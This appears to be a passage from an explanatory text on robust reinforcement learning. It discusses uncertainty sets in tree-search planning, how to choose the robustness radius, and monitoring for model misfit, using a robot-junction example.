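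Robust planning can even appear to improve performance when the planner's model is accurate. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) added uncertainty sets to a tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross slippery ice while avoiding holes. When the chance of slipping was 0.3 in both the planner's model and the real environment, the standard search reached the goal in 10% of runs. The robust versions reached it in 12% with a total variation (TV) set, 32% with a Wasserstein set (based on how far probability has to move) and 35% with a chi-square set.

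An exact planner would perform at least as well as a robust one in the model it plans with. The standard search must therefore have found a policy far from the best one, and Dam and colleagues suggest that pessimism led the robust planners to more reliable decisions. Robustness didn't reduce performance compared with the standard planner they used, which may be the comparison that matters to a user. But a better search might have achieved the same improvement without an uncertainty set.

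### Setting the radius

The radius combines an estimate of how wrong the model could be with a judgement about how much return to give up for protection. Statisticians can use the confidence limits described earlier to set the part that covers sampling error. People who know B's maintenance record and planned software updates are better placed to judge how much B might change after the data were collected. Neither group has special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

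A's developers have an incentive to choose a small radius because it raises the reported floor and usually the nominal return, while the people in B bear part of the harm from a collision. This is a reason for an outside assessor to set the radius, or at least approve it. But an assessor who is blamed for accidents and not for delays has the opposite incentive, and may demand so much caution that the junction goes unused.

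As with the attack budget, it helps to report the radius at which the decision changes. At a single junction that radius is 0.05, so engineers have to judge whether B could ever fail to yield more than 10% of the time. On the trip with 20 junctions, they have to judge whether more than ten robots could misbehave on the same day. They can look for evidence on both in incident records, in tests of B with degraded sensors, and in data from other places where the same software runs.

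Many researchers instead choose the radius that gives the best results in tests. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) makes this easier by adding robustness after training. Before acting, the agent uses a learned model to simulate the next few steps. It shifts each predicted state by up to the radius in the direction that most lowers the estimated value, then picks the actions that do best in these pessimistic simulations. Operators can therefore change the radius without retraining, but every step takes more computation.

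Herremans and colleagues tested several radii on a simulated hopping robot whose body mass differed from the training value. Radii of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 worked about equally well, and 0.12 did worse. This range of good settings helps a developer who can't determine the exact value. But a radius chosen this way reflects the disturbances in the test rather than the possible errors in the model, so it doesn't make the robust value a lower bound on performance. Their method also uses the ordinary value function in place of the robust one and has no formal guarantee.

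With several learners, the choice of radius can change the behaviour it is meant to cover. If a large radius makes A detour every time, B may learn to stop yielding, as in the first section. B is then more dangerous to the next robot that tries to cross, and measuring B's failure rate would seem to justify the large radius. Evaluators should therefore collect data on how B behaves towards robots that try to cross as well as those that detour.

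### When reality lies outside the set

The floor is no longer guaranteed if the real dynamics are outside the set, but the return doesn't necessarily fall far below it. If every real row is within TV distance x of the corresponding row of some kernel in the set, the tight version of the simulation lemma limits how far the return can fall below the floor. This limit is reassuring for a single crossing but not for a long task, where an error of one percentage point can roughly halve the return.

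Caution about one hazard can also expose the agent to another that the set leaves out. The detour looks safe because its value in the model is a guaranteed 4. If it crosses a weak bridge with a 10% chance of giving A a payoff of −50 instead, its expected value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1.4, while "go" is still worth 7 in the nominal model. A larger radius around B's behaviour makes this mistake more likely, because it pushes A towards the detour. The evaluator must also consider what could go wrong with the cautious option.

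Operators can monitor for signs that the set no longer fits and switch to a fallback policy if any appear. Suppose the set allows B to fail to yield up to 8% of the time. At that rate, 14 or more failures in 100 independent crossings would have a probability of less than 3%, so they would be good evidence that the set is wrong. But each of those failures causes a collision if A goes. An alarm based on late braking or near misses could sound much earlier, provided the engineers have checked that these signs become more frequent before collisions do.
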